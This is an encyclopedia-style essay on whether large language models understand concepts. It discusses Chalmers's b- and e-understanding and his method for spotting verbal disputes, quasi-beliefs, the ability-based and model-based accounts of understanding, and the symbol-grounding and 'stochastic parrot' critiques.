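# Whether large language models understand concepts: Chalmers's kinds of understanding and the debate over conceptual engineering

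## What it means for a language model to understand a concept

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They define words, explain theories and correct people's mistakes about both. Since the early 2020s, computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists have argued over whether the models understand the concepts they use. The argument is partly about the models and partly about the word "understand", which has no agreed definition and is applied to languages, ideas, theories and other people.

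Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) described the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. They wrote that, until shortly before then, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. Models such as GPT-3 changed some researchers' minds. In a 2022 survey, 480 natural-language processing researchers responded to the claim that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The paper's list of abilities that models lacked is now out of date, but better models do not by themselves settle the survey question, which was about what is possible in principle. Someone who disagreed in 2022 on the grounds that text carries only the form of language could give the same reason today.

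### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The units are called neurons because they loosely resemble those in the brain. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. The network predicts what comes next, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

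The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, training rewards correct ones. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

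Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain how a language model processes text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers that one can think of as encoding the token's potential meanings. The vectors then pass through many layers, where a mechanism called attention adjusts them based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both sports and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

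Whatever in a language model corresponds to the concept of inflation lies in its weights and in the patterns of activity that the word sets off. Nobody writes in a definition; the model learns this during training because it helps with prediction or with earning rewards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a network does by its internal mechanisms, look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that match a single concept a person would recognise. In one experiment that Keller and Eisenmann describe, researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and traced two steps inside it, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. So far the method works only for some prompts.

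### Concepts, and having them in part

A concept is a mental representation, or an ability, that lets a thinker think of a thing or kind as what it is, for example of water as water and not just as whatever is in the glass. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, report that most cognitive scientists take concepts to be representations, something like words in an inner language. Some philosophers take them to be abilities, so that having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Others identify concepts with abstract objects, the meanings that words express. The choice between representations and abilities affects how to test whether a machine has a concept. An examiner can look for an ability in what the system does, but good behaviour is at most a clue to a representation, so someone also has to look inside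 the system.

Concepts combine into propositions, and people can take different attitudes to the same proposition. A pensioner may hope that inflation will fall, while a heavily indebted neighbour fears that it will. Philosophers call hopes, fears, beliefs and desires propositional attitudes. People disagree about whether machines have any, and the debate is older than language models. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that it can make sense to say a chess program thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even when nothing inside the program represents that thought. A more cautious approach is to say that a system has a quasi-belief if observers can interpret its behaviour as showing a belief, whether or not it really has one.

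Having a concept does not require mastering it. In 1979, the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis but also believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. This is false, since arthritis affects only joints. But it still seems to be a belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about an ailment that only he calls arthritis, because he uses the word to mean what his doctor means and would accept her correction. According to *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (Greenberg 2007), Burge's arguments have convinced most philosophers that people can think with concepts they do not fully grasp. The arguments also support semantic externalism, the view that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on the environment or the linguistic community, not only on what is in the thinker's head.

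The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" for the representation that refers to something, and "conception" for the information a thinker draws on in classifying and reasoning about that thing. The patient and his doctor share a concept but have different conceptions. A language model holds a great deal of information about inflation, probably more than most economists can recall. If it also has the concept, something must make that information be about inflation, and the parties disagree about what could do so.

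Philosophers work on concepts in two ways that are easy to confuse. Conceptual analysis is the attempt to state what an existing concept covers, usually by proposing a definition and testing it on cases. For example, someone might define inflation as a rise in prices. But if a frost doubled the price of coffee while everything else got cheaper, few people would call that inflation, so the definition needs to change, perhaps to "a sustained rise in the general level of prices". Conceptual engineering is the design, implementation and evaluation of new or revised concepts. For example, economists devised "core inflation" to measure inflation without the swings in food and energy prices. The concept is judged by whether it is useful for that purpose, so the fact that food is part of the cost of living is not an objection to it. Some philosophers now propose similar work on the concept of understanding.

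### A language, a concept, a subject

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes linguistic understanding, which is competence with words and their meanings, from understanding why something is so and understanding a whole subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a widely shared view that understanding a subject means grasping connections, such as which events depend on which others. Understanding a concept falls between linguistic understanding and understanding a subject.

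An eight-year-old who speaks fluent English can pick out the subject and verb of "Inflation ate my savings" without having the concept of inflation. A shopkeeper in Ankara who speaks no English has the concept, which she knows by a Turkish word, and uses it whenever she raises her prices. But if she doesn't know why prices are rising, or what would happen if the central bank raised interest rates, she doesn't understand inflation the way an economist does. Nor does a student who has memorised the textbook chapter but can't answer an exam question that changes one of its assumptions.

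A person must have the concept of inflation to understand an explanation of it, though many people who have the concept can't explain inflation. Language models seem to break this pattern. They explain inflation well on request, and many critics accept this while denying that the models have the concept at all. These critics attribute the fluent explanation to knowing how such explanations go. So when two people argue about whether a chatbot "understands inflation", one may be thinking of its command of English or its grasp of economics, while the other is thinking of whether its words are about prices at all.

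### Accounts of machine understanding

Once the object is fixed, we still have to say what understanding it would consist in. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, puts every such question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target. Both need to be specified. S might be language models as a class, one particular trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person prompting it. An answer for one may not hold for the others.

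For the relation between S and T they describe two core accounts, which they call model-based and ability-based, and two requirements that a theorist can add to either. They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed distances. EQUATION calculates the distance as

d = ½ × g × t²

where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION is slightly off for real objects. On the imagined test it gets 76% of the answers right, and LOOK-UP gets 83%.

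On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of performance. Anyone who takes this test to measure the relevant performance must conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a model-based account, understanding is a matter of having the right representations, algorithms or other internal properties. EQUATION then understands falling objects better, because it represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP only lists instances. The two scientists in the example agree on every fact about the programs but disagree about which one understands better.

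A defender of the ability-based account can reply that EQUATION produces a good answer for a time that is not in the table, while LOOK-UP produces none. If understanding is the ability to cope with new cases, both accounts can favour EQUATION. This improves the ability-based account but makes it harder to apply, since someone must now decide how far to extrapolate from a finite set of successes. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped to predict which option was correct. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guessing.

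To judge understanding by a system's internals, theorists have to say which internal properties matter, and the methods for detecting those properties are still unreliable. A representation might also sit in a system without affecting its behavior. Few people would say that someone who constantly misapplied Newton's law understood it, whatever a brain scan showed. Still, the ability-based and model-based accounts do lead to different conclusions about actual systems. Chen and colleagues cite a model that learned from taxi journeys and predicted routes well. When researchers reconstructed the street map implicit in its predictions, they found streets that could not exist. The model passes an ability-based test on the narrow task but fails a model-based one.

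The first possible addition is an etiological requirement, which says that the model or ability must have the right kind of causal history connecting it to the target. Suppose an AI therapist learns about a patient named Alex over months of conversation, and a second Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in the same internal state. Many people would say that it understands the first Alex but not the second. Its performance and internal structure can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both. A phenomenological requirement adds subjective experience. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she uses the word correctly.

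Under this framework, the same chatbot could count as understanding inflation on one account but not on another. It might answer every examination question correctly and so meet the ability standard, yet fail the model-based one because researchers find no structure inside it linking money, spending and prices. If they did find one, a critic with an etiological requirement would still ask whether text written by people who buy things connects the system closely enough to actual prices. Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of standard depends on the purpose: performance may matter most in a tool, internal structure in a system that scientists study to learn about cognition, and history or experience in a companion or therapist.

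### Four answers

That neutrality is useful for anyone designing a test, but it does not tell us whether one of the accounts is right about what understanding is. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the disagreement is partly verbal, meaning that some of it exists only because the parties use "understand" differently. The word can mean behaving as if one understands or experiencing as if one does. This diagnosis can be overused. Margolis and Laurence observe that one could turn almost any disagreement into a verbal one by giving each side its own term, such as "good1" and "good2" for rival theories of moral goodness, and the substantive disagreement would still be there.

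Other writers think that models lack something they need, and that choosing different words won't supply it. Some of them think the missing thing is grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for, through the senses, action or some other causal route. A model that learns from text learns which words go together, and on this view it needs that connection too. The usual reply is that the people who wrote the text were in contact with the world, and that the model inherits the connection from them, much as people today can refer to Napoleon without having met him.

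Another objection is that models lack experience. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle". A language model can use the word correctly, but it has never felt a tickle, and on this view understanding the word means connecting it with a sensation rather than with more words. The example suits the argument because a tickle is a sensation, but it is less obvious what sensation a person would have to connect with "inflation" to understand that word.

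The remaining answer is that the right internal structure is enough for understanding. Some of its defenders locate meaning in conceptual role, which is how a concept figures in a system's inferences and connects to other concepts. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable prediction. He argues that current systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. Keller and Eisenmann use an analogy from biology to answer doubts that training a system to guess the next token could produce anything so sophisticated. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

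## Chalmers's kinds of understanding and his claim that the question is partly verbal

On 24 March 2023, New York University hosted a debate on whether language models need a connection to the senses to mean or understand anything. David Chalmers, who teaches philosophy and neural science there, argued that in general they do not. At the end of his slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he turned to the broader question of whether language models understand. He wrote that people may need to engineer new concepts of understanding to answer it well. He proposed B-understanding, which is behaving as if one understands, and E-understanding, which is experiencing as if one understands.

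A person can have either e-understanding or b-understanding without much of the other. A student who leaves a lecture on inflation feeling that it all made sense, but can't answer any questions about it, has e-understanding without much b-understanding. A teacher who answers the same questions correctly while thinking about dinner may have b-understanding without much e-understanding. Neither term implies that the person really understands, since both definitions contain an "as if".

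Chalmers thought that the language models of the time might b-understand but not e-understand. He then asked whether, beyond that, they really understand, and wrote that "at some point this becomes a verbal question". On his final slide, he answered four questions. He said that language models don't need sensory grounding to think and understand, though they do need it for some sorts of thinking and understanding. He also said that they don't need it to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. He answered "Mu" to the fourth question, whether current models understand.

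"Mu" is the Japanese reading of a Chinese word for "not" or "without". In a well-known Zen story, a monk asks the master Zhaozhou whether a dog has Buddha-nature, and Zhaozhou replies with this word. Many English-speaking readers know it from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where it means that neither yes nor no is a correct answer because something is wrong with the question. Someone who has never cheated in an exam might give this answer when asked whether they have stopped cheating. Chalmers didn't explain the word on his slide, but his remark about verbal questions suggests he thought the question rests on a mistaken assumption that "understand" picks out one thing, so that a single further fact remains to be found after we know how the models behave and whether they have experiences.

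"Mu" is a different answer from "sort of". In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association earlier that year, Chalmers (2023) had suggested that the models of the day might be borderline thinkers, as fish might be. "Sort of" suits a borderline case of a single concept with a vague boundary, such as a man who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. "Mu" suits a question that uses a word with several meanings, each of which might give a clear answer.

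Chalmers returned to the subject in a June 2024 talk at the Université du Québec à Montréal. In the abstract, UQAM's *Stochastic Parrots or Emergent Reasoners* (2024), he promised to distinguish varieties of "understanding" that models may or may not possess, but he did not name them. His older work explains how he would find out whether a dispute about them was verbal.

### Banning the word

Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The answer is yes if "going round" the squirrel means being north of it, then east, south and west, but no if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who see this stop arguing, because they never disagreed about where the man or the squirrel was.

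Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the sentence only because they disagree about the meaning of some word in it. The dispute is partly verbal if they also disagree about something else. The parties need not mean different things by the word. Like Burge's patient with arthritis, both may defer to their community's use of it. They would then mean the same thing and one of them would be mistaken about what that is, but their argument about the squirrel would be just as pointless.

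Since people often can't define the words they use, comparing definitions is an unreliable way to detect verbal disputes. Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination" instead. Take a sentence S that two people disagree about and a word T in it that may be causing the trouble. Ban T and its synonyms. Then look for a sentence S′ in the remaining vocabulary that they also disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the one over S. As a rough test of "part", he gives two conditions:

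- if they came to agree that S′ is true, they would agree that S is true;
- if they came to agree that S′ is false, they would agree that S is false.

If they find such an S′, and their disagreement about it isn't itself verbal, they were arguing at least partly about the world. Sentences about how people should use T don't count. With one important exception, if they find no such sentence, the dispute was verbal. For example, two astronomers who agree about Pluto's size and orbit may have nothing left to argue about when they can't say "planet".

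Suppose Ines and Paul, who both teach economics, have spent a term asking a chatbot about inflation. They agree about every answer it gave and about how it would answer questions they haven't tried, but Ines says it understands inflation and Paul says it doesn't. Under the ban, they can't use "understand", "grasp" or "comprehend". They also can't use "b-understand" or "e-understand", because the definitions of those terms contain the word "understand", so they must describe the behaviour or the experience directly.

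Ines now says that the chatbot explains inflation correctly and adapts when someone changes an assumption in the question, and Paul agrees. Ines accepts Paul's point that it has never run out of money at the end of the month because prices went up. They look for other disagreements and find none. Both think that the chatbot would rarely mislead their students, and they have the same opinions about how it works inside and whether it has experiences. Chalmers suggests numbering the meanings in such cases. The chatbot has understanding1, the ability to explain and adapt, but lacks understanding2, which also requires a life that involves money. Ines and Paul accept both statements, so their dispute was verbal.

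In another version, the ban exposes a disagreement about mechanism. Paul thinks the chatbot assembles its answers from stored fragments of textbooks. Ines thinks it has learned an internal model of how money, spending and prices affect each other, and uses that model to work out its answers. Interpretability researchers could in principle find out who is right. Chalmers's two conditions help to settle whether this disagreement was what divided them over "understands". If Ines would withdraw her claim on learning that there was no such model, and Paul would withdraw his on learning that there was one, then they were arguing about the mechanism. But Ines might say that a machine that gives such answers understands inflation, however it produces them. In that case, they had a verbal disagreement about "understands" as well as a real one about mechanism.

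Or suppose that they agree about the mechanism too, but Paul says that nothing is going on for the chatbot when it works out an answer, whereas Ines thinks that it has some faint experience of the problem. If the word "experience" is banned, they can switch to "conscious", or ask whether there is something it is like to be the chatbot, but these express the same idea. If those are banned as well, Ines and Paul can no longer state what they disagree about. By the rule so far, their dispute would be verbal, but Chalmers makes an exception for it. He thinks that some concepts, which he calls bedrock concepts, are so basic that no simpler words exist in which to clarify a disagreement about them. His own example is two people who agree about everything else in a mouse but not about whether it is conscious. He acknowledges that Dennett disagrees. Dennett thinks that once we know what a system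 can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. The method can't decide between Chalmers and Dennett, because the ban leaves people unable to state their disagreement whether it is verbal or about a bedrock concept.

Two people can therefore have a verbal dispute over the sentence "The chatbot understands inflation" while another two have a real dispute over it. Chalmers made this point in 2011, when he wrote that whether a question is verbal depends on who is disputing it and what they already agree on. His 2023 slide is best read as shorthand. It applies to people who already agree on what the models do, whether they have experiences and, presumably, how they work inside, but few people in the debate agree on all of that.

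Banning a word can also reveal a hidden disagreement. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends a similar exercise for "artificial intelligence". People who seem to expect the same thing may turn out to expect quite different things when they have to describe it without that term, or words such as "computers" and "think". Two teachers who both say that chatbots understand inflation might discover that one is talking about exam answers and the other about consciousness.

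Someone might still insist on asking which of understanding1 and understanding2 is really understanding. Chalmers replies that linguists can find out how people use the word, and that nothing else depends on the answer once everyone agrees about the properties of both. He gave a similar reply in the 2023 address to the possible objection that only human-style thought counts as thought, and that a machine could have at most "schmought". He doubted that the word "thought" works that way, and added that schmought seemed good enough.

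Chalmers allows that verbal questions can matter when the choice of word has consequences. Whether an act counts as torture may be partly a question about a word, but the answer can seriously affect how people treat the act. "Understand" could become important in the same way. If a law required anyone who marks an exam to understand the subject, a court would have to decide whether a chatbot qualified, and it could not avoid that decision by listing the word's different meanings.

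A diagnosis of verbal dispute also needs evidence in each case. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal accuses careful people of a pointless exercise, and so carries a heavy burden of proof. That burden would be hard to meet for the debate about language models as a whole. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace these disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Such disagreements can be partly verbal, but they would hardly disappear if everyone agreed on how to use "understand".

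### Beliefs without minds

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers had already applied his method to belief. He advised philosophers to list the roles they want the concept to play and see which states play them, instead of asking what belief is. One state, B1, might play some of these roles, while B2 and B3 play others, and not much depends on which state is called "belief".

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this approach to machines. The paper is about explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. He thinks these attitudes matter for safety because a system that represents an earthquake as having happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. He distinguishes several notions close to the ordinary notion of belief, which he calls belief1, belief2 and so on, and says disputes over which is really belief will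 be at least partly verbal. People may still disagree substantively about which systems have states of each kind. For example, if belief1 requires consciousness, distinguishing it from belief2 doesn't show whether a chatbot has it.

For researchers who don't want to wait for an answer, Chalmers proposes generalized propositional attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70, though it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. The category also covers a mouse's map-like representation of places, which has content about the world but isn't structured like a sentence. Chalmers notes that a critic might think belief requires understanding, among other things, and that AI systems lack it. Such a critic can accept generalized attitudes without giving up the objection, and can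 help work out what goals a system has.

Later in 2025, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers defined a similar notion by behaviour alone. He argues that the chatbots people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if it is behaviourally interpretable as believing that p, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme" (quoted in Congdon's 2025 critical essay, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Quasi-desire is defined the same way.

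The definition comes from interpretivism, the view that being interpretable in this way is all there is to believing something. Chalmers notes that most philosophers think belief takes more than that, so he applies the definition to a new word, "quasi-belief", and calls the result quasi-interpretivism. Interpretivism may be false as a theory of belief, but quasi-interpretivism only stipulates what the new word means, so it can fail only by not being useful.

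One use is to explain what a chatbot does. Physicists also use "inflation" to mean the rapid expansion of the very early universe. If a student asks a chatbot when inflation ended, its answer will depend on whether it quasi-believes that she is asking about cosmology or about prices. She can find out which, and correct the chatbot if it has misread her, without a theory of machine minds.

A quasi-belief can accompany a real belief. A shopkeeper who believes that prices will rise also has the quasi-belief, because she behaves in ways that are interpretable as believing it. In the abstract of a public lecture with the same title, Chalmers (2026) described language models as "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves open the possibility that they are also agents.

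According to Congdon, Chalmers attributes the quasi-beliefs to what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the step before. He rejects the trained model as the holder of quasi-beliefs because its weights are only numbers and do nothing until hardware runs them. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, since a company may move a conversation between machines from one message to the next, and even switch models partway through. Two threads running on the same model can have different quasi-beliefs, one about a student of cosmology and the other about a pensioner worried about her savings.

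Chalmers's definition covers beliefs and desires. One could extend it to understanding by saying that a system quasi-understands inflation if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of someone who understands inflation. This extension, which is not Chalmers's own, would be close to b-understanding. The main difference is that it would make explicit that somebody has to interpret the behaviour.

### How much behaviour is enough

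Chalmers concedes that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can be interpreted as believing that a flat has a certain layout and desiring to cross it. Congdon thinks this makes the notion too weak to be of much help. ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot that often turned people's statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet talking to a current model seems to him different in kind. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita makes a related complaint about interpretivism itself, that it ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. That complaint has less force against Chalmers, because ascribing a quasi-belief to a Roomba is not ascribing a mental state to it.

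B-understanding is also more demanding than it can seem. A machine may need very little to have some quasi-belief or other, but to b-understand a subject it has to handle unfamiliar questions and changed assumptions. A Roomba never behaves as if it understands inflation. Neither does ELIZA, which might respond to a question about what happens to prices if a central bank doubles the money supply by asking why the user is interested in central banks. BERT scored highly on a test of arguments by relying on verbal cues, so by this standard it did not b-understand the arguments.

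A defender can add a further condition. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretivists such as Dennett say that being interpretable as having beliefs is enough for having them only if talk of beliefs and desires explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. ELIZA probably fails this condition, because a programmer can explain its replies by its short list of rules. A modern chatbot is a better candidate, since nobody can usefully explain its answer about inflation by listing billions of weights. Chalmers could build the condition into his "appropriate interpretation scheme", but this would not restrict the notion to language models. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that many theories of this family also ascribe beliefs and desires to simpler systems that produce no language.

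Congdon also worries that a model's quasi-beliefs don't last. If he tells a model to play a villain, they reverse at once, and he thinks a state that a single prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction about what a character would say. Chalmers answers that a consistent core is enough to interpret a system as having quasi-beliefs, and that it may have them in some areas and lack them in others. He treats unreliable answers similarly in *Propositional Interpretability*. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief, whereas an answer that depends on the prompt suggests that the model judges differently at different times.

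The villain example is a better argument against attributing opinions to a model than against attributing understanding to it. A model playing a wicked central banker may recommend ruinous inflation, but to do this well it has to get right what causes inflation and whom it harms. If its grasp of the economics stayed the same in every role, its changing opinions would be no reason to deny that it b-understands inflation.

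### Between behaviour and experience

LOOK-UP and EQUATION are two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. If LOOK-UP's table contains EQUATION's answers for every duration that anyone will ever enter, the two programs give every user the same answers. Presumably neither experiences anything. A scientist might still think that EQUATION understands falling objects better. If b-understanding and e-understanding were the only kinds, she could only be arguing about a word, but she has noticed a real difference, since only EQUATION calculates its answers.

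This is a good objection to a division into exactly two kinds. But Chalmers did not say on his slides that there were only two, and his own work requires a kind of understanding that depends on internal processing. In the 2023 address he argued that a program which truly minimised its errors in predicting text would plausibly need deep models of the world, along with genuine thought and understanding. He then listed ways to resist this argument, one of which was that unthinking algorithms could predict text as well as thinking ones. Since the two would perform equally well and he had set aside objections from consciousness, the difference between them has to lie in how they process information.

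Others already include internal processing in how they divide the subject. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining their internal representations and their dispositions to act. Neither of these is experience, and internal representations are not behaviour either.

If a third kind belongs on the list, more facts have to be settled than the slides suggest before the question of whether models "really" understand becomes verbal. Someone who knows how a chatbot behaves, and is sure that it has no experiences, may still have to find out how it arrives at its answers. Chalmers can easily accept this, since he expects most philosophical words to be associated with several useful concepts, each suited to a different purpose. People may, however, invent a new kind of understanding whenever an argument gets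 difficult. His method of elimination offers some protection, because anyone who proposes a new kind has to say, without using "understand", what a system of that kind has that others lack, as the scientist who prefers EQUATION can.

### What counts as behaviour

People say a chatbot "explains" inflation and "corrects" a student's mistake. Explaining and correcting are things people do on purpose, with words they mean. If "behaviour" means acts like these, attributing b-understanding to a chatbot already assumes part of what the term was supposed to leave open. Calling the chatbot's output "quasi-behaviour" would only raise the question of what quasi-behaviour is.

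The best reply is to describe the behaviour only as the sequence of tokens that the model produced, which is why some writers prefer "output" to "behaviour". Ines and Paul can agree on exactly what the output was without agreeing that the chatbot has told them anything.

The words "as if" bring interpretation back in. With a suitable code book, someone could read any output in any number of ways. For example, "prices rise when money loses value" could be read as giving a bishop's position in a game of chess. Chalmers therefore needs to require an appropriate interpretation scheme, and something has to make one scheme more appropriate than another. Philosophers worked on the same problem for human beings in the 1970s. Donald Davidson wanted to derive a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about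 the stranger. Chalmers describes a computational version for AI systems, in which the interpreter may use the algorithm, the network's weights and activity, and relevant facts about the environment.

Even without looking inside the chatbot, we have grounds for preferring English to the chess code. If we read the chatbot's output as English, we can predict a good deal about what it will produce next, for instance that it will answer a question about wages by mentioning prices. The chess code lets us predict nothing, and we have to extend it for every new sentence. So it isn't arbitrary to say that the chatbot behaves as if it understands inflation.

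This success does not show that the chatbot's words are about prices. B-understanding doesn't require them to be, as long as people can systematically read them that way. A critic can therefore agree that a language model b-understands inflation and still deny that its words are about anything.

### The question people wanted answered

Congdon thinks Chalmers has sidestepped the interesting problem, and that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. He complains that one could replace GPT-5 with ELIZA in much of the paper without changing its arguments in substance. The complaint is fair about the stipulated terms. A widow who wonders whether the chatbot she has talked to for months understands her grief will learn nothing from hearing that the chatbot b-understands it, because she wouldn't have kept talking to it if she didn't already know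 that.

A stipulated term can still help her see what she is asking. She may want to know whether the chatbot feels anything when she describes her husband's death, which is an open question about consciousness. Or she may want to know whether it has formed an accurate picture of her or says the same things to every widow. She could partly test that by asking it about something she mentioned in March. Chalmers doesn't dismiss either kind of question. *Propositional Interpretability* keeps a separate project of finding out whether AI systems have genuine mental states, alongside the project that doesn't depend on their having minds.

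Chalmers denies that after all of these questions there remains another substantive one about whether the chatbot really understands. An opponent could answer that "understand" is a bedrock concept, as Chalmers thinks "conscious" is, so the question is real even though nobody can put it in other words. This is possible, but the evidence is against it. Ines and Paul run out of words almost immediately when they ban "conscious" and its synonyms, but when they ban "understand" they still have a great deal to say about abilities, internal models, experience and what the chatbot's words refer to, and much of the real debate is about these things.

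In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) recommends caution with the old words and does not propose a new one. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations where someone engages with the world, finds something out and adjusts what they say and do. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot can't. He thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as developers add capabilities to such systems, up to cameras and robot bodies. His approach keeps the differences between people and machines in view, which the prefix "quasi" may not do, since it applies in the same way to a Roomba, a chatbot and a person. But his approach gives people little help in describing the many current systems that can examine a photograph of the pot but can't walk over to it.

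## The view that understanding needs senses or a speaker's intentions

Critics have two main arguments that when a chatbot writes about inflation, its words aren't about prices. The grounding objection is that symbols mean something to a system only if its senses connect them to things. The other argument is that words have meaning only if whoever produced them meant something by them, and that language models can't mean anything. The two arguments often appear together, but giving a model a camera might meet the first and would do little to meet the second.

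### Symbols defined by other symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, and he compared the search to a merry-go-round. He thought the task difficult but perhaps not hopeless for an adult who already speaks another language, since code-breakers do something similar using their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it impossible for someone with no first language, and he saw a computer program as being in that position.

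Harnad was writing about programs that combine symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret such symbols, as they can interpret the words in a book, but the meaning is in the reader's head and not in the book. He drew the same lesson from John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules that require no understanding of Chinese. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own.

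His proposed solution starts with the senses. The system keeps copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and compares them to judge how alike two views are. It then learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. Once it has learned some words this way, it can learn others from descriptions. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

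*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a reader who already knows enough of the words in a dictionary's definitions doesn't have to keep looking up words endlessly, and it examines how small that starting vocabulary could be. A system therefore doesn't need to have seen everything it talks about. A machine that had some contact with coins, bread and shops might learn "inflation" entirely from text.

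The problem seems to apply to language models too, though less clearly. Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed only at symbolic AI, and that his own solution combined symbols with neural networks, which would learn the features. A language model is itself a neural network. But if it derives a word's vector purely from how people use the word alongside other words, that vector seems no more connected to prices than a dictionary entry is.

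### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller presented the best-known version of this worry in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

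Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between linguistic forms, such as written marks, and what people use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment has access only to the forms, as does a model that learns from text alone. They conclude that neither can learn meaning, and that a sensitive enough test would reveal this.

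The prediction about tests has held up poorly. A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks because people have written a great deal about both, and the model has learned from trillions of words, while the octopus had only one correspondence to learn from. Someone could answer that the test wasn't sensitive enough, but if no conversation would ever be sensitive enough, the claim about tests is no longer a prediction. The claim about meaning has held up better, since it never depended on the octopus getting things wrong. An octopus that listened to enough cables might give perfect advice about bears without knowing that bears exist.

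A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance). They meant that a model strings pieces of language together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. People often use the phrase to say that models just repeat what they have read, which is mostly false. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text found nowhere in their training data. This doesn't refute the original idea, because a model could produce a new sentence that means nothing to it.

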